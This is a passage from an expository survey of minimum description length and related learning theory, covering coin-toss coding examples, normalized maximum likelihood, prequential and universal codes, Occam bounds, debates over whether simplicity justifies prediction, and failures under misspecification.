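For the coin, the first part specifies a probability of heads. The number of heads in 100 tosses can be anything from 0 to 100, so specifying the observed frequency exactly takes log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits, for a total of 94.8 bits. Choosing from only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 takes log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits, which reduces the total to 91.6 bits.

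Rounding does little harm because the code length changes slowly near the best value. Using 0.69 instead of 0.7 adds 0.03 bits, using 0.65 adds 0.8 bits and using 0.6 adds 3.1 bits. The extra length is roughly proportional to the square of the error and to the number of tosses, n. With four times as many tosses, the errors must be half as large to keep the extra length the same. This requires twice as many values on the list, so identifying one takes one more bit. The number of bits needed to identify a value therefore grows as ½ log₂ n.

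Each parameter of a model therefore takes about ½ log₂ n bits to describe, where n is the sample size, and k parameters take about (k/2) log₂ n bits. For one parameter and 100 tosses this is 3.3 bits, slightly less than the list of eleven values takes, and it would make the total 91.5 bits. The same penalty appears in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz also published in 1978. Wallace and Boulton's step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for the same reason.

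With 70 heads, the biased-coin model needs 91.6 bits and the fair coin needs 100, so minimum description length selects the biased coin. With 55 heads, the best-fitting biased coin needs 99.3 bits, but stating its parameter raises the total to 103.5. The fair coin still needs 100, so it is selected. Someone who looked only at the fit would choose the fair coin only if exactly half the tosses were heads.

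The same calculation can choose between models with different numbers of parameters. A Markov chain of order k predicts each symbol from the k symbols before it, and with binary data it has 2^k parameters. For the sequence in which 0001 repeats 2,500 times, the best step is now about 0.01, and each parameter takes 6.7 bits. A chain of order 0, which is a biased coin, needs about 8,120 bits, one of order 1 needs 6,900 and one of order 2 needs 5,030. With order 3, every symbol after the first three is predictable, and the total falls to 56 bits, nearly all of which describe the eight parameters. Order 4 predicts no better but has sixteen parameters, so the total rises to 111 bits. The method therefore chooses order 3. Stating the order takes a few more bits.

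The two-part code's weakness is that somebody has to design the list of hypotheses. The evenly spaced list works poorly for coins that almost always land the same way. It has no value between 0.9 and 1, so it needs 21.8 bits for 99 heads in 100 tosses, while the best coin needs only 8.1. A list with smaller steps near 0 and 1 would do better. Grünwald notes that for many models, including Markov chains, almost any fixed code for the hypotheses is good enough in the long run. If one of the listed hypotheses is true, the method eventually selects it. With small samples, however, different codes can lead to different choices.

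### Mixtures of all the coins

In the 1980s Rissanen found that he could avoid the list altogether by using a single distribution for the whole model and never stating a parameter. One such distribution is a mixture, like the universal prior but with coins in place of programs:

P(x) = ∫ P_θ(x) w(θ) dθ.

Here θ is the probability of heads, P_θ(x) is the probability of the sequence x if the coin has that θ, and w is a prior over the values of θ. For coins a computer can easily evaluate the integral. If w is uniform, a sequence of n tosses with h heads has the probability

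P(x) = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of different sequences with h heads. For 70 heads this gives log₂ 101 + log₂ C(100, 70) = 6.66 + 84.60 = 91.3 bits.

The two terms can be read as the lengths of two parts of a message, the first giving the number of heads and the second identifying which sequence with that number occurred. Boulton and Wallace (1969), in *The information content of a multistate distribution*, made a related point about two competing formulas for the information in a population. The formulas disagreed because they assumed different prior knowledge in the receiver, and they became essentially equivalent once the information needed to convey that knowledge was added to each. In the coin example, a receiver who already knows the number of heads needs only 84.6 bits, while any other receiver needs an additional 6.7.

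A mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior. The two-part code is wasteful because it has several codewords for every sequence, such as one using the 0.7 coin and another using the 0.6 coin, but uses only the shortest. A mixture adds the probabilities of all of them. For the eleven coins with equal weights, the mixture reduces the total from 91.6 bits to 91.4.

The uniform mixture gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule of succession. For the tosses head, head, tail, the rule gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the formula above gives the same number. In 1981 Raphail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov studied a similar rule. After h heads in n tosses, it gives another head a probability of

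(h + ½)/(n + 1).

The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives extra weight to coins that nearly always fall the same way. Its code length for 70 heads in 100 tosses is 91.8 bits, slightly more than with Laplace's rule. If all 100 tosses are heads, however, it uses 4.1 bits and Laplace's rule uses 6.7. For any sequence of n tosses, its regret against the best coin in hindsight is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

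The regret bound of −log₂ w does not apply directly to a continuous range of coins, because each coin has zero weight. But all the coins within about 1/√n of the best one fit the data nearly as well, and their combined weight is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Minus the logarithm of this weight is ½ log₂ n plus a constant. Each parameter therefore adds as many bits as in the two-part code, but no one has to choose a step size.

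### Normalized maximum likelihood

In 1987 the Russian information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found the code with the smallest worst-case regret, and it uses no prior.

Ideally each sequence would get the probability that its own best coin gives it. For two tosses, a coin that always lands heads gives HH a probability of 1, and one that always lands tails gives TT a probability of 1. The best coin for HT or TH is the fair one, which gives each of them 1/4. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so they are not probabilities and no code has the corresponding lengths. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which do add up to 1. The general formula is

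P_NML(x) = P_best(x)(x) / Σ P_best(y)(y), summed over all sequences y of the same length,

where best(x) is the value of θ that gives x the highest probability. Statisticians call this the normalized maximum likelihood distribution.

The regret of the normalized maximum likelihood distribution is the logarithm of the sum in its denominator, which is the same for every sequence. For two tosses it is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. No other distribution has a smaller worst-case regret, because probabilities add up to 1 and any other distribution must therefore give at least one sequence a lower probability, which raises the regret on that sequence. For 100 tosses the sum is about 13.2 and the regret is 3.7 bits, so the code length for a sequence with 70 heads is 91.9 bits.

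The table compares the codes, in bits, for 100 tosses with different numbers of heads.

| Code | 70 heads | 55 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best coin in hindsight (not a usable code) | 88.1 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Two-part code with eleven coins | 91.6 | 103.5 | 3.5 |
| Mixture with Laplace's rule | 91.3 | 102.3 | 6.7 |
| Mixture with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule | 91.8 | 102.9 | 4.1 |
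| Normalized maximum likelihood | 91.9 | 103.0 | 3.7 |

Normalized maximum likelihood is not the shortest code in any of the three columns. Its advantage is only in the worst case, which for Laplace's rule is all heads or all tails. All four usable codes for a biased coin lead to the same decisions here. Normalized maximum likelihood selects the biased-coin model when there are at least 62 heads or at most 38, which happens with a fair coin about 2 percent of the time.

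Rissanen connected Shtarkov's result to model selection in 1996, with a formula for the regret when n is large:

(k/2) log₂ (n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

The remaining error shrinks to zero as n grows. In the formula, k is the number of parameters and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the data change as θ changes. For a coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π. With 100 tosses, the formula gives 3.65 bits, while the exact value is 3.72. The formula holds under regularity conditions, one of which is that the best parameter stays away from the edge of its range. It can be badly wrong when there are nearly as many parameters as data points.

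Grünwald interprets the regret as the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that could be distinguished using the data. Roughly 13 coins can be distinguished with a hundred tosses, so a list of about that many was enough for the two-part code. The 1996 formula also explains why models with the same number of parameters may differ in complexity. Grünwald describes an experiment in which In-Jae Myung and colleagues compared Stevens' and Fechner's formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks, each of which has two parameters. They generated small samples from Fechner's formula, with added noise, and then fitted both formulas. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67 percent of the trials, although it was the wrong one, because it can fit more patterns.

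Economists have the same problem with theories of how people choose between gambles. Cueva simulated choices from two theories with two parameters each. The complexity penalty was 2.7 bits for expected utility theory and 7.4 bits for a rival, dual theory. When expected utility theory had generated the data, methods that only count parameters identified it in 48 percent of the simulations. Cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting, identified it in 68 percent, and normalized maximum likelihood in 99 percent. When dual theory had generated the data, every method was right at least 99 percent of the time. The simulations somewhat favor normalized maximum likelihood, because one of the two theories was always exactly true.

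### Predicting one toss at a time

The sum over all possible sequences is hard to calculate for many models, and one must know the length of the data in advance. A prequential code requires neither. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid proposed it independently in 1984. At each step the forecaster estimates the parameters from the data so far, uses them to predict the next item and adds the log loss to a running total:

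L(x) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a message from Alice to Bob, who have agreed on the estimation method beforehand. Bob decodes the first item, makes the same estimate from it as Alice did, and can then decode the next. Alice never sends him the parameters, but by the end he can calculate all of them. The extra code length needed to learn the parameters is therefore spread over the forecasts, which are poor at first and improve with more data.

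The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule estimates the probability of heads as the frequency of heads so far, after adding half a head and half a tail to the counts. Without this addition, two tails at the start would give heads a probability of zero, and a head on the third toss would then have an infinite log loss. For coins, the prequential code with this rule is the same as the mixture, so it also takes 91.8 bits for 70 heads. In most other models the two codes are similar but not identical.

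Prequential codes also explain why total code length guards against overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data. Each forecast is tested on an item that was not used in the estimate. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, compare this to cross-validation, except that the test always runs forward in time and uses log loss. A flexible model may fit the full data set very well, but if it needs many items to reach that fit, its early losses add to the total code length. The guarantee is weaker than for mixtures, because the usual proofs show that the regret is about (k/2) log₂ n only on average, or with probability 1, for data from a distribution in the model, and not for every possible sequence. However, the code needs only a method that can be trained repeatedly, and later researchers have used it even for neural networks.

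### Codes for much wider classes of sources

A biased coin has one parameter, and a Markov chain of fixed order has a fixed number of them. Information theorists also wanted codes that would work for nearly any source of symbols, not only for sources like these. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published two such codes, in 1977 and 1978. Methods derived from theirs compress ZIP files and GIF images.

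The 1978 version cuts the data into phrases, each of which is the shortest piece that has not occurred as a phrase before. It divides four repetitions of 0001 into

0 | 00 | 1 | 000 | 10 | 001 | 0001.

Each phrase consists of an earlier phrase, or nothing, followed by one more symbol, so the code replaces it with the number of the earlier phrase and that symbol. In a regular sequence the phrases quickly get longer, but each one still takes only a few bits to encode. For 2,500 repetitions of 0001, there are at most about 280 phrases, each encoded in ten bits or less, so the total is less than 3,000 bits instead of 10,000.

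Ziv and Lempel proved that, for every stationary ergodic source, the number of bits their code uses per symbol approaches the entropy rate, which is the lowest average any code can reach. A source is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same at all times, and a stationary source is ergodic if the long-run frequencies in a single sequence match those probabilities. They also proved, without assuming any probabilities, that on any individual sequence the code does as well in the long run, per symbol, as any encoder with a fixed finite memory.

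Both results concern the average per symbol, so the total excess can still grow without limit. For coin tosses, the excess of Lempel–Ziv coding grows almost in proportion to the number of tosses, while that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule grows only with the logarithm. Lempel–Ziv coding would usually take more than 100 bits for 100 tosses, because long repetitions are rare and the references to earlier phrases take up too much space. It covers a wider class of sources than the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule but has a weaker guarantee for any particular amount of data. In 1993 Paul Shields proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable, by showing that no code approaches the entropy rate at any guaranteed speed for all stationary ergodic sources.

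Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, covers a narrower class and has a much stronger guarantee. It is meant for sources in which the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, but how many varies. After a 1, for instance, the next symbol might depend only on that 1, while after a 0 it might depend on the last two or three symbols. A tree can represent such a rule, with each branch ending in a context that has its own probability that the next symbol is a 1. If the tree may look back at most five places, there are 458,330 possible trees.

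The method mixes all of them without going through them one by one. For each context s it calculates

P(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P(0s) × P(1s).

P_KT(s) is the Krichevsky–Trofimov probability of all the symbols that followed s, treated as tosses of a single coin. The second term splits these symbols into two groups according to the symbol one place further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) equals P_KT(s) because no further split is possible. P(s) for the empty context is the probability of the whole sequence. When a new symbol arrives, the computer updates P(s) only for the contexts on one branch, which means six values if the maximum depth is five.

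For a tree with S contexts, the regret is at most

(S/2) log₂ (n/S) + S + 2S − 1 bits,

if n is at least S. The first two terms are the cost of learning the S coins, and the rest is the cost of learning the tree. The bound compares the method with the best tree and the best coins in hindsight, and it holds for every binary sequence, wherever it came from. A tree with four contexts can predict the repetitions of 0001 perfectly, so the 10,000 symbols take at most 34 bits plus the few opening symbols. The 100 coin tosses take at most one bit more than with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule alone, or 92.8 bits, because the tree that ignores the past has a weight of one half. A later extension removed the limit on the depth, and its bits per symbol approach the entropy rate for all stationary ergodic sources.

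### What the statistician still has to choose

All these codes are universal only relative to a class of models. If 100 coin tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, half are heads, so every code for a biased coin needs at least 100 bits, and the fair coin gives the shortest code. A Markov chain of order 1 describes the same tosses in about eight bits, but choosing by total code length would select it only if it were among the candidates.

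The 1996 version of the method solves much of the problem of arbitrary languages within a model class. Normalized maximum likelihood gives the same code length whether one describes a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds, because the formula depends only on the distributions, not their labels. With a uniform prior, the code length depends on which parameter one uses, because a prior that is uniform over the probability of heads is not uniform over its square.

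Nevertheless, a code without an explicit prior can behave much as if it had one. For coins and many other common models, normalized maximum likelihood becomes indistinguishable from a mixture weighted by Jeffreys' prior as n grows. For coins, this is the prior behind the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. It puts 41 percent of its weight on coins whose probability of heads is below 0.1 or above 0.9, where a uniform prior puts 20 percent. These weights follow from minimizing the worst-case regret, so using the code doesn't require believing that extreme coins are common.

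Even this approach cannot treat infinitely many models alike. The order of a Markov chain, for example, can be any whole number, and no code can give infinitely many numbers codewords of the same length. Grünwald uses a code that takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for each whole number k ≥ 1. The length increases slowly with k, so the preference for small numbers is mild.

A similar difficulty arises within a single model if the data have no natural limits. Suppose that the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average. If the sample average must lie between −10 and 10, the regret of normalized maximum likelihood for 100 measurements is 6.3 bits. If it may lie between −1 million and 1 million, the regret is 22.9 bits. Without any limit the regret is infinite, so the method has no solution for one of the most common models in statistics.

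Grünwald and Roos deal with this by multiplying the probability of the data by a luckiness function, v(θ), before choosing the best parameter:

P(x) = max P_θ(x) v(θ) / Σ max P_θ(y) v(θ).

Each maximum is over all values of θ, and the sum becomes an integral for continuous data. If v is the same everywhere, this is Shtarkov's original formula. If v is larger for some parameter values, the user is lucky when the data match those values, and the regret is smaller. If they don't match, good results take more data. Unlike a prior, v need not add up to 1, as long as the denominator is finite. The two-part code is closely related to a special case of this formula, in which v is zero except on a list of separate values.

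A luckiness function is meant to express a hope rather than a belief. A statistician might have 100 variables that could help predict an outcome. One natural code specifies how many variables the model uses, then which ones, so a model with three variables takes 24 bits to specify and one with 50 takes 103. The statistician may be almost certain that all 100 have some small effect, and may still use this code in the hope that a few of them will predict well enough for now. A Bayesian who used the corresponding prior probabilities would be claiming that the small models are likely to be true, or at least that it is best to predict as if they were.

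The numbers differ in meaning, but the two would make the same choice from the same data. Either way, the method will do well early if the world happens to resemble the favored models. Grünwald and Roos prefer a constant luckiness function whenever the regret is finite. When it is infinite, they suggest setting aside the first few observations to define the function, so that the user does not have to invent one. They accept that the choice is still up to the user and is often partly subjective.

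## 1987 to 2026: does a short description predict well?

Minimum description length selects a hypothesis because the hypothesis shortens the record of data already seen. The procedure does not refer to new data, so we need a separate argument that the hypothesis will also predict well. Since 1987 researchers have proved several theorems that connect short descriptions to good prediction, each with its own assumptions.

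### The Occam bound

The simplest of these theorems is about classifiers, which give each example a label such as "spam" or "not spam". It assumes that the training examples and any new ones are drawn independently from the same unknown source. A classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example, and its training error is the share of the training examples that it mislabels.

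If someone picks a classifier before seeing the examples, its training error is a good estimate of its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error on m examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples, the chance of underestimating the true error by more than two percentage points is at most about 1 in 3,000. But a learner picks its classifier after seeing the examples, and if it has a million to choose from, some may have a training error far below their true error. The remedy is to allow a wider margin of error for classifiers with longer codewords.

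Choose a prefix code for classifiers before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the length of the codeword for classifier h. Let δ be the total risk of failure one is willing to accept, such as 5 percent, and give each classifier the share δ × 2^(−L(h)) of it. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Then set each classifier's margin ε so that e^(−2mε²) equals its share. The chance that at least one classifier exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), and therefore at most δ. Solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

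true error ≤ training error + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

For a 1,000-bit classifier, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is √[(693 + 3) / 20,000], or about 0.19. If its training error is 5 percent, its true error is at most about 24 percent. The table gives the margin for other cases at the same confidence.

| Length of the classifier's codeword | Margin with 10,000 examples | Margin with 1,000,000 examples |
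|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| 100,000 bits | more than 1 (no information) | 0.19 |

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published the original version, for data without noise, in *Occam's razor* (1987), named after the old principle of preferring simpler explanations. In their setting, some rule labels everything correctly, and the learner considers only rules that fit all m examples. A rule with a true error above ε fits them all with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. This gives a smaller margin, so a 1,000-bit rule that fits all 10,000 examples has a true error of at most 6.7 percent.

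Their main concern was computing time. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits the data is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. They proved that a rough approximation is enough. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defines an Occam algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time and returns a rule that fits all m examples and takes at most ℓ^c × m^α bits to describe. Here ℓ is the length of the true rule in bits, c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. Without the limit on α, the algorithm could return a list of the examples, whose length is proportional to m. Suppose that ℓ is 100, c is 1 and α is ½. With 10,000 examples, the rule may take 10,000 bits, and its true error may be as high as 50 percent. With a million examples, it may take 100,000 bits, but the limit on its error falls to 6.7 percent.

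In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse. For many classes of rules, if any fast learning algorithm exists, then so does an Occam algorithm. The condition is that a rule with a few exceptions added must still belong to the class. A nearly correct rule, with its few mistakes on the sample listed as exceptions, then becomes a fairly short rule that fits the whole sample. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) returns to this topic.

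### Any code fixed in advance

The proof of the Occam bound uses only Kraft's inequality, so the bound holds for any prefix code chosen before the data. Suppose we generate 1,024 random programs of a million bits each and assign each a 10-bit codeword. With 10,000 examples, their margin is 0.022, the same as it would be if the 10-bit codewords went to the 1,024 shortest programs in some language. Most of the random programs will have high training errors, but the margin is valid for all of them.

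The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* with rules whose serial numbers are prime. Most of these numbers are enormous, so the rules are long and complicated, but the bound still works because there are few of them. An equally sparse random set of rules would work just as well. Judea Pearl had already noticed this in a 1978 paper that Blumer and his colleagues built on. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote him as writing that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

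Ming Li, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi later restated the theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*. Their version does not depend on a particular way of writing rules down, but it still requires choosing a reference machine.

### Barron and Cover's theorem

In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved a theorem about the two-part code itself. The hypotheses are now probability distributions, and the data are n independent draws from a distribution P. Barron and Cover defined the index of resolvability as the smallest value, over all distributions Q on the learner's list, of

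L(Q)/n + D(P‖Q),

where L(Q) is the length of the codeword for Q and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The index limits the average number of extra bits per data point that the two-part code needs compared with a code based on P. Barron and Cover showed that the selected distribution approaches P at least as fast as the index shrinks, apart from a constant factor. Good compression therefore does imply good estimates in this setting.

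Suppose a coin lands heads one time in three, and the list contains 0.3 with a 4-bit codeword and 0.33 with an 8-bit one. Using 0.3 adds 0.0037 bits per toss, while using 0.33 adds almost nothing. Up to about 1,080 tosses, 0.3 gives the lower index because its shorter codeword outweighs its worse fit. Beyond that, 0.33 gives the lower index. The learner does not have to know in advance how much precision the data can support.

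The guarantee is simplest if the length of the hypothesis's codeword is counted twice in the total. A later form of the theorem then limits the expected squared Hellinger distance between P and the selected distribution, which is another standard measure of their difference. For every Q on the list, this expected value is at most 2L(Q) ln 2/n plus the divergence in natural units. If P itself has a 50-bit codeword, the limit after 10,000 data points is 0.007.

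The theorem assumes that the list contains P or distributions arbitrarily close to it. Sterkenburg's proof that a Bayesian mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities also requires the true source to be in the mixture.

### Do these theorems justify Occam's razor?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that a version of the Occam bound "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. He also likes that users need only decide which hypotheses to consider, without assigning a probability to each, but they do have to assume something about how the examples arise.

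Pedro Domingos had argued against such a justification in the late 1990s. He distinguished the claim that simplicity is desirable in itself from the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have the lower true error. He rejected the second claim because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is a possible domain where it is less accurate. He also thought that people read too much into the Occam bound. If you choose a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data and one of them fits, you can trust it, but the theorem doesn't help you choose the set.

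Some experimental evidence supported his view. In 1996 Geoffrey Webb added branches to finished decision trees without changing how they classified any training example. On average, the more complex trees predicted new cases better. Webb's procedure relied on the assumption that similar objects probably have the same label, and in his tests this inductive bias was more useful than a preference for small trees.

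The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", is the framework Blumer and his colleagues used.) He proved a parallel theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a finite class. If the original theorem justified Occam's razor, the parallel one would justify the opposite principle. Herrmann also objected that the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to express it, and argued that an Occam algorithm tacitly assumes that its restricted set contains a hypothesis close enough to the true rule to fit the sample.

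Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that his "Anti-Occam" algorithm is not well defined in general, because most languages allow arbitrarily long descriptions and so have no most complex hypotheses. They also deny that an Occam algorithm needs the extra assumption, because its length limit is never below the length of the true rule, so the set of rules within the limit always includes the true one. A learner that favors complexity has no comparable way to include it. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 2^1,024 possible rules. The set of all rules with descriptions longer than 100 bits contains nearly every one of them, so identifying a rule takes about 1,024 bits, as many as a complete table of labels for all the objects.

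The reply succeeds against the literal version of the algorithm. Kraft's inequality limits how many hypotheses a code can give short codewords, so in an infinite class every code treats almost all hypotheses as complex. But it doesn't determine which hypotheses come first. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the theorem gives no reason to believe simple hypotheses, and that hypotheses could be ordered by something other than length. They see starting with short descriptions and raising the length limit as a practical way to search when little is known about the problem. They suggest that the 1987 paper's remarks on Occam's razor were "decorative prose", which specialists know not to take literally.

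### Simplicity relative to a model

Tom Sterkenburg tries to save part of the justification by applying simplicity to classes of hypotheses rather than to single hypotheses. His "core argument", in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen.

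The VC dimension does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down, but it can disagree with other ideas of simplicity. Sine curves with an adjustable frequency have only one parameter, yet they can match any labels on suitably chosen sets of points of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite. Domingos took this as evidence that the VC dimension does not measure simplicity. Sterkenburg thinks it is reasonable to call a class complex when it can fit almost anything.

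Training errors are reliable for all hypotheses in a class at once if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension d, by a theorem that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The margin of error is then proportional to √[(d + ln(1/δ))/m], where m is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. A guarantee that the best-fitting hypothesis is close to the best in the class therefore requires a class of limited complexity, and a simpler class gives a stronger guarantee. This reasoning, which Sterkenburg calls a means-ends argument, does not assume that the truth is simple.

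Taken alone, the argument would lead one to choose a class with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is also model-relative, so the best hypothesis in the class may still be bad. Knowledge of the subject has to limit how far one simplifies. Sterkenburg also warns that the 95 percent is often misread. It is the probability, before the sample is drawn, that the method will succeed, and trusting the particular hypothesis the method produces takes a further argument.

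A sequel on regularization, published in 2026 under the same main title, deals with learners who don't want to commit themselves to one small class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* describes a method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that uses a whole series of classes, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each class n has a VC dimension d(n) and a weight w(n), and the weights add up to at most 1. The method selects the hypothesis that minimizes its training error plus a penalty proportional to

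√[(d(n) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m].

This is the Occam bound with codewords for classes instead of single hypotheses. The learner can now consider polynomials of every degree, and the data help determine how complex the answer should be. But the user still chooses the series and its weights. The argument gives a good reason to put small classes ahead of large ones that contain them, but no reason to prefer one small class to another, which is the difficult choice for a learner with no knowledge of the field.

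### When every hypothesis is false

Rissanen wanted a method that did not assume any model was true. But in 2004, Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed a classification problem in which minimum description length does worse than the best available classifier, no matter how much data it gets. The failure occurs under misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis available to the learner is exactly true.

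In a version with round numbers, each example has a label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an endless list of features that are also 0 or 1. Each hypothesis predicts that the label equals one particular feature. In 30 percent of the examples, which are easy, every feature equals the label. In the other 70 percent, which are hard, feature 0 equals the label five times out of seven, while all the other features are independent coin tosses. Feature 0 is therefore wrong on 20 percent of all examples, and every other feature on 35 percent. To turn predictions into a code for the labels, each hypothesis also includes an error rate, assumed to be the same for every example. That assumption is false, because mistakes occur only on hard examples.

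After 10,000 examples, feature 0 has made about 2,000 mistakes, and encoding the labels with its help takes about 7,220 bits. About 7,000 of the examples are hard. Any other feature matches the labels on all the hard examples with probability 2^(−7,000), but the list of features is infinite, so some feature does, typically at a position near 2^7,000. Stating that position takes about 7,000 bits, plus a few dozen to make the code a prefix code. The labels then need no more bits, because this feature has made no mistakes. The total is nearly 200 bits shorter than with feature 0, so minimum description length selects this feature, which will be wrong on 35 percent of new examples. The difference in length grows in proportion to the sample, so the wrong choice becomes more certain with more data.

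Bayesian inference fails too. Many features have matched the labels by luck, and on a new hard example they divide about evenly, so the mixture gives each label a probability near one half and loses about one bit. On easy examples the features all agree, and the mixture loses almost nothing. Its average log loss is about 0.70 bits per label, compared with 0.72 for feature 0. The mixture compresses the labels better than the best single hypothesis, which is consistent with the regret bound, but it makes more mistakes.

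This does not contradict the Occam bound. The lucky feature has a 7,000-bit codeword, so its margin alone is 0.49, well above its true error of 0.35. If feature 0 has a 1-bit codeword, the bound limits its error to about 0.21. A learner that minimized this bound instead of the total code length would choose correctly. Barron and Cover's theorem does not apply, because no single hypothesis comes close to the true distribution.

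The endless list of features is artificial, but a similar problem can occur in ordinary statistics. In 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen reported simulations of linear regression in which about half the data points had no noise, while the model assumed the same noise level at every point. Standard Bayesian methods gave too much weight to models with many variables and predicted poorly until the samples were large.

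### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less influence. The learner multiplies the log loss of each hypothesis by a learning rate η between 0 and 1, and so minimizes

L(H) + η × L(D | H).

With η = 0.9, the total for feature 0 falls from about 7,220 to 6,500 bits. The perfectly matching feature still takes more than 7,000 bits to identify, and none of the features that match less well has a total below 6,900 bits, so the learner now selects feature 0.

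The right rate depends on how the model is wrong, which the learner doesn't know, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, their method goes through the data in order and scores each forecast as if the learner had drawn one hypothesis at random according to its current weights. It keeps the rate with the lowest total expected loss. Scoring single hypotheses reveals the problem because each lucky feature produces confident errors on hard examples, whereas the mixture's forecasts there are close to one half. But a low rate wastes data when the model is right. At a rate of ½, the learner needs about twice as many observations as at a rate of 1 to reach the same odds between two hypotheses.

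### Searches that miss the shortest description

Dividing the whole formula by η shows that a lower learning rate has the same effect as a heavier penalty on the hypothesis. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study this penalty as a factor λ, equal to 1/η, for learners that cannot find the best hypothesis. The learner repeatedly selects a hypothesis whose total

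λ × L(H) + L(D | H)

is close to the minimum, and uses it to predict the next symbol. They assume that the true source is one of the hypotheses, so their results do not cover misspecification.

Even an exact search has a much weaker guarantee than a mixture. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved in 2005 that the expected sum of squared errors is finite for λ = 1, but their limit for a source with a 50-bit codeword is 21 × 2^50, or about 24 quadrillion. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem gives a limit of about 35 for the mixture by the same measure. Li and colleagues show that the weaker limit cannot be improved much in the worst case. A learner that selects one hypothesis at a time may follow a huge number of wrong ones in turn, while a mixture gives each of them only a little weight.

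If the search always comes within a fixed number of bits, C, of the minimum, the total error stays finite for every λ ≥ 1. The limit on that error is proportional to λ × 2^(C/λ), so at λ = 1, increasing C by one bit doubles the limit.

The guarantee fails below λ = 1, as tosses of a fair coin show. For 1,000 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis has a total of about 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that lists the tosses has a codeword of about 1,000 bits and no log loss, so with λ = 0.9 its total is about 900 bits. The learner can then memorize the past tosses and predict the next one with complete confidence, but it will be wrong half the time.

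A search that comes within a fixed percentage of the minimum has no guarantee for any λ. A tolerance of 1 percent, for example, is about 10,000 bits after a million fair tosses. Encoding those tosses with a 0.55 probability of heads takes only about 7,250 bits more than encoding them with the correct probability of 0.5. This excess grows no faster than the tolerance, so the learner may use the wrong probability forever. These are worst cases, in which the rule permits a bad choice that a particular search method might never make. Still, getting within 1 percent of the best compression is not enough to ensure good predictions, even with unlimited data.

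### Compression measured during training

The description length of a model with many parameters is hard to determine. To measure it, Yang and colleagues use the regret of the prequential code against the final model, calculated over successive blocks of training data. They prove that, on average, this regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters. The code for the parameters comes from the training method and gives short codewords to parameters that the method often produces.

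The result holds only if the final model fits the training labels well and the exact labels can't be recovered from its parameters. Many different sets of labels must therefore lead to much the same parameters. The theorem doesn't cover models that underfit or memorize, and nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

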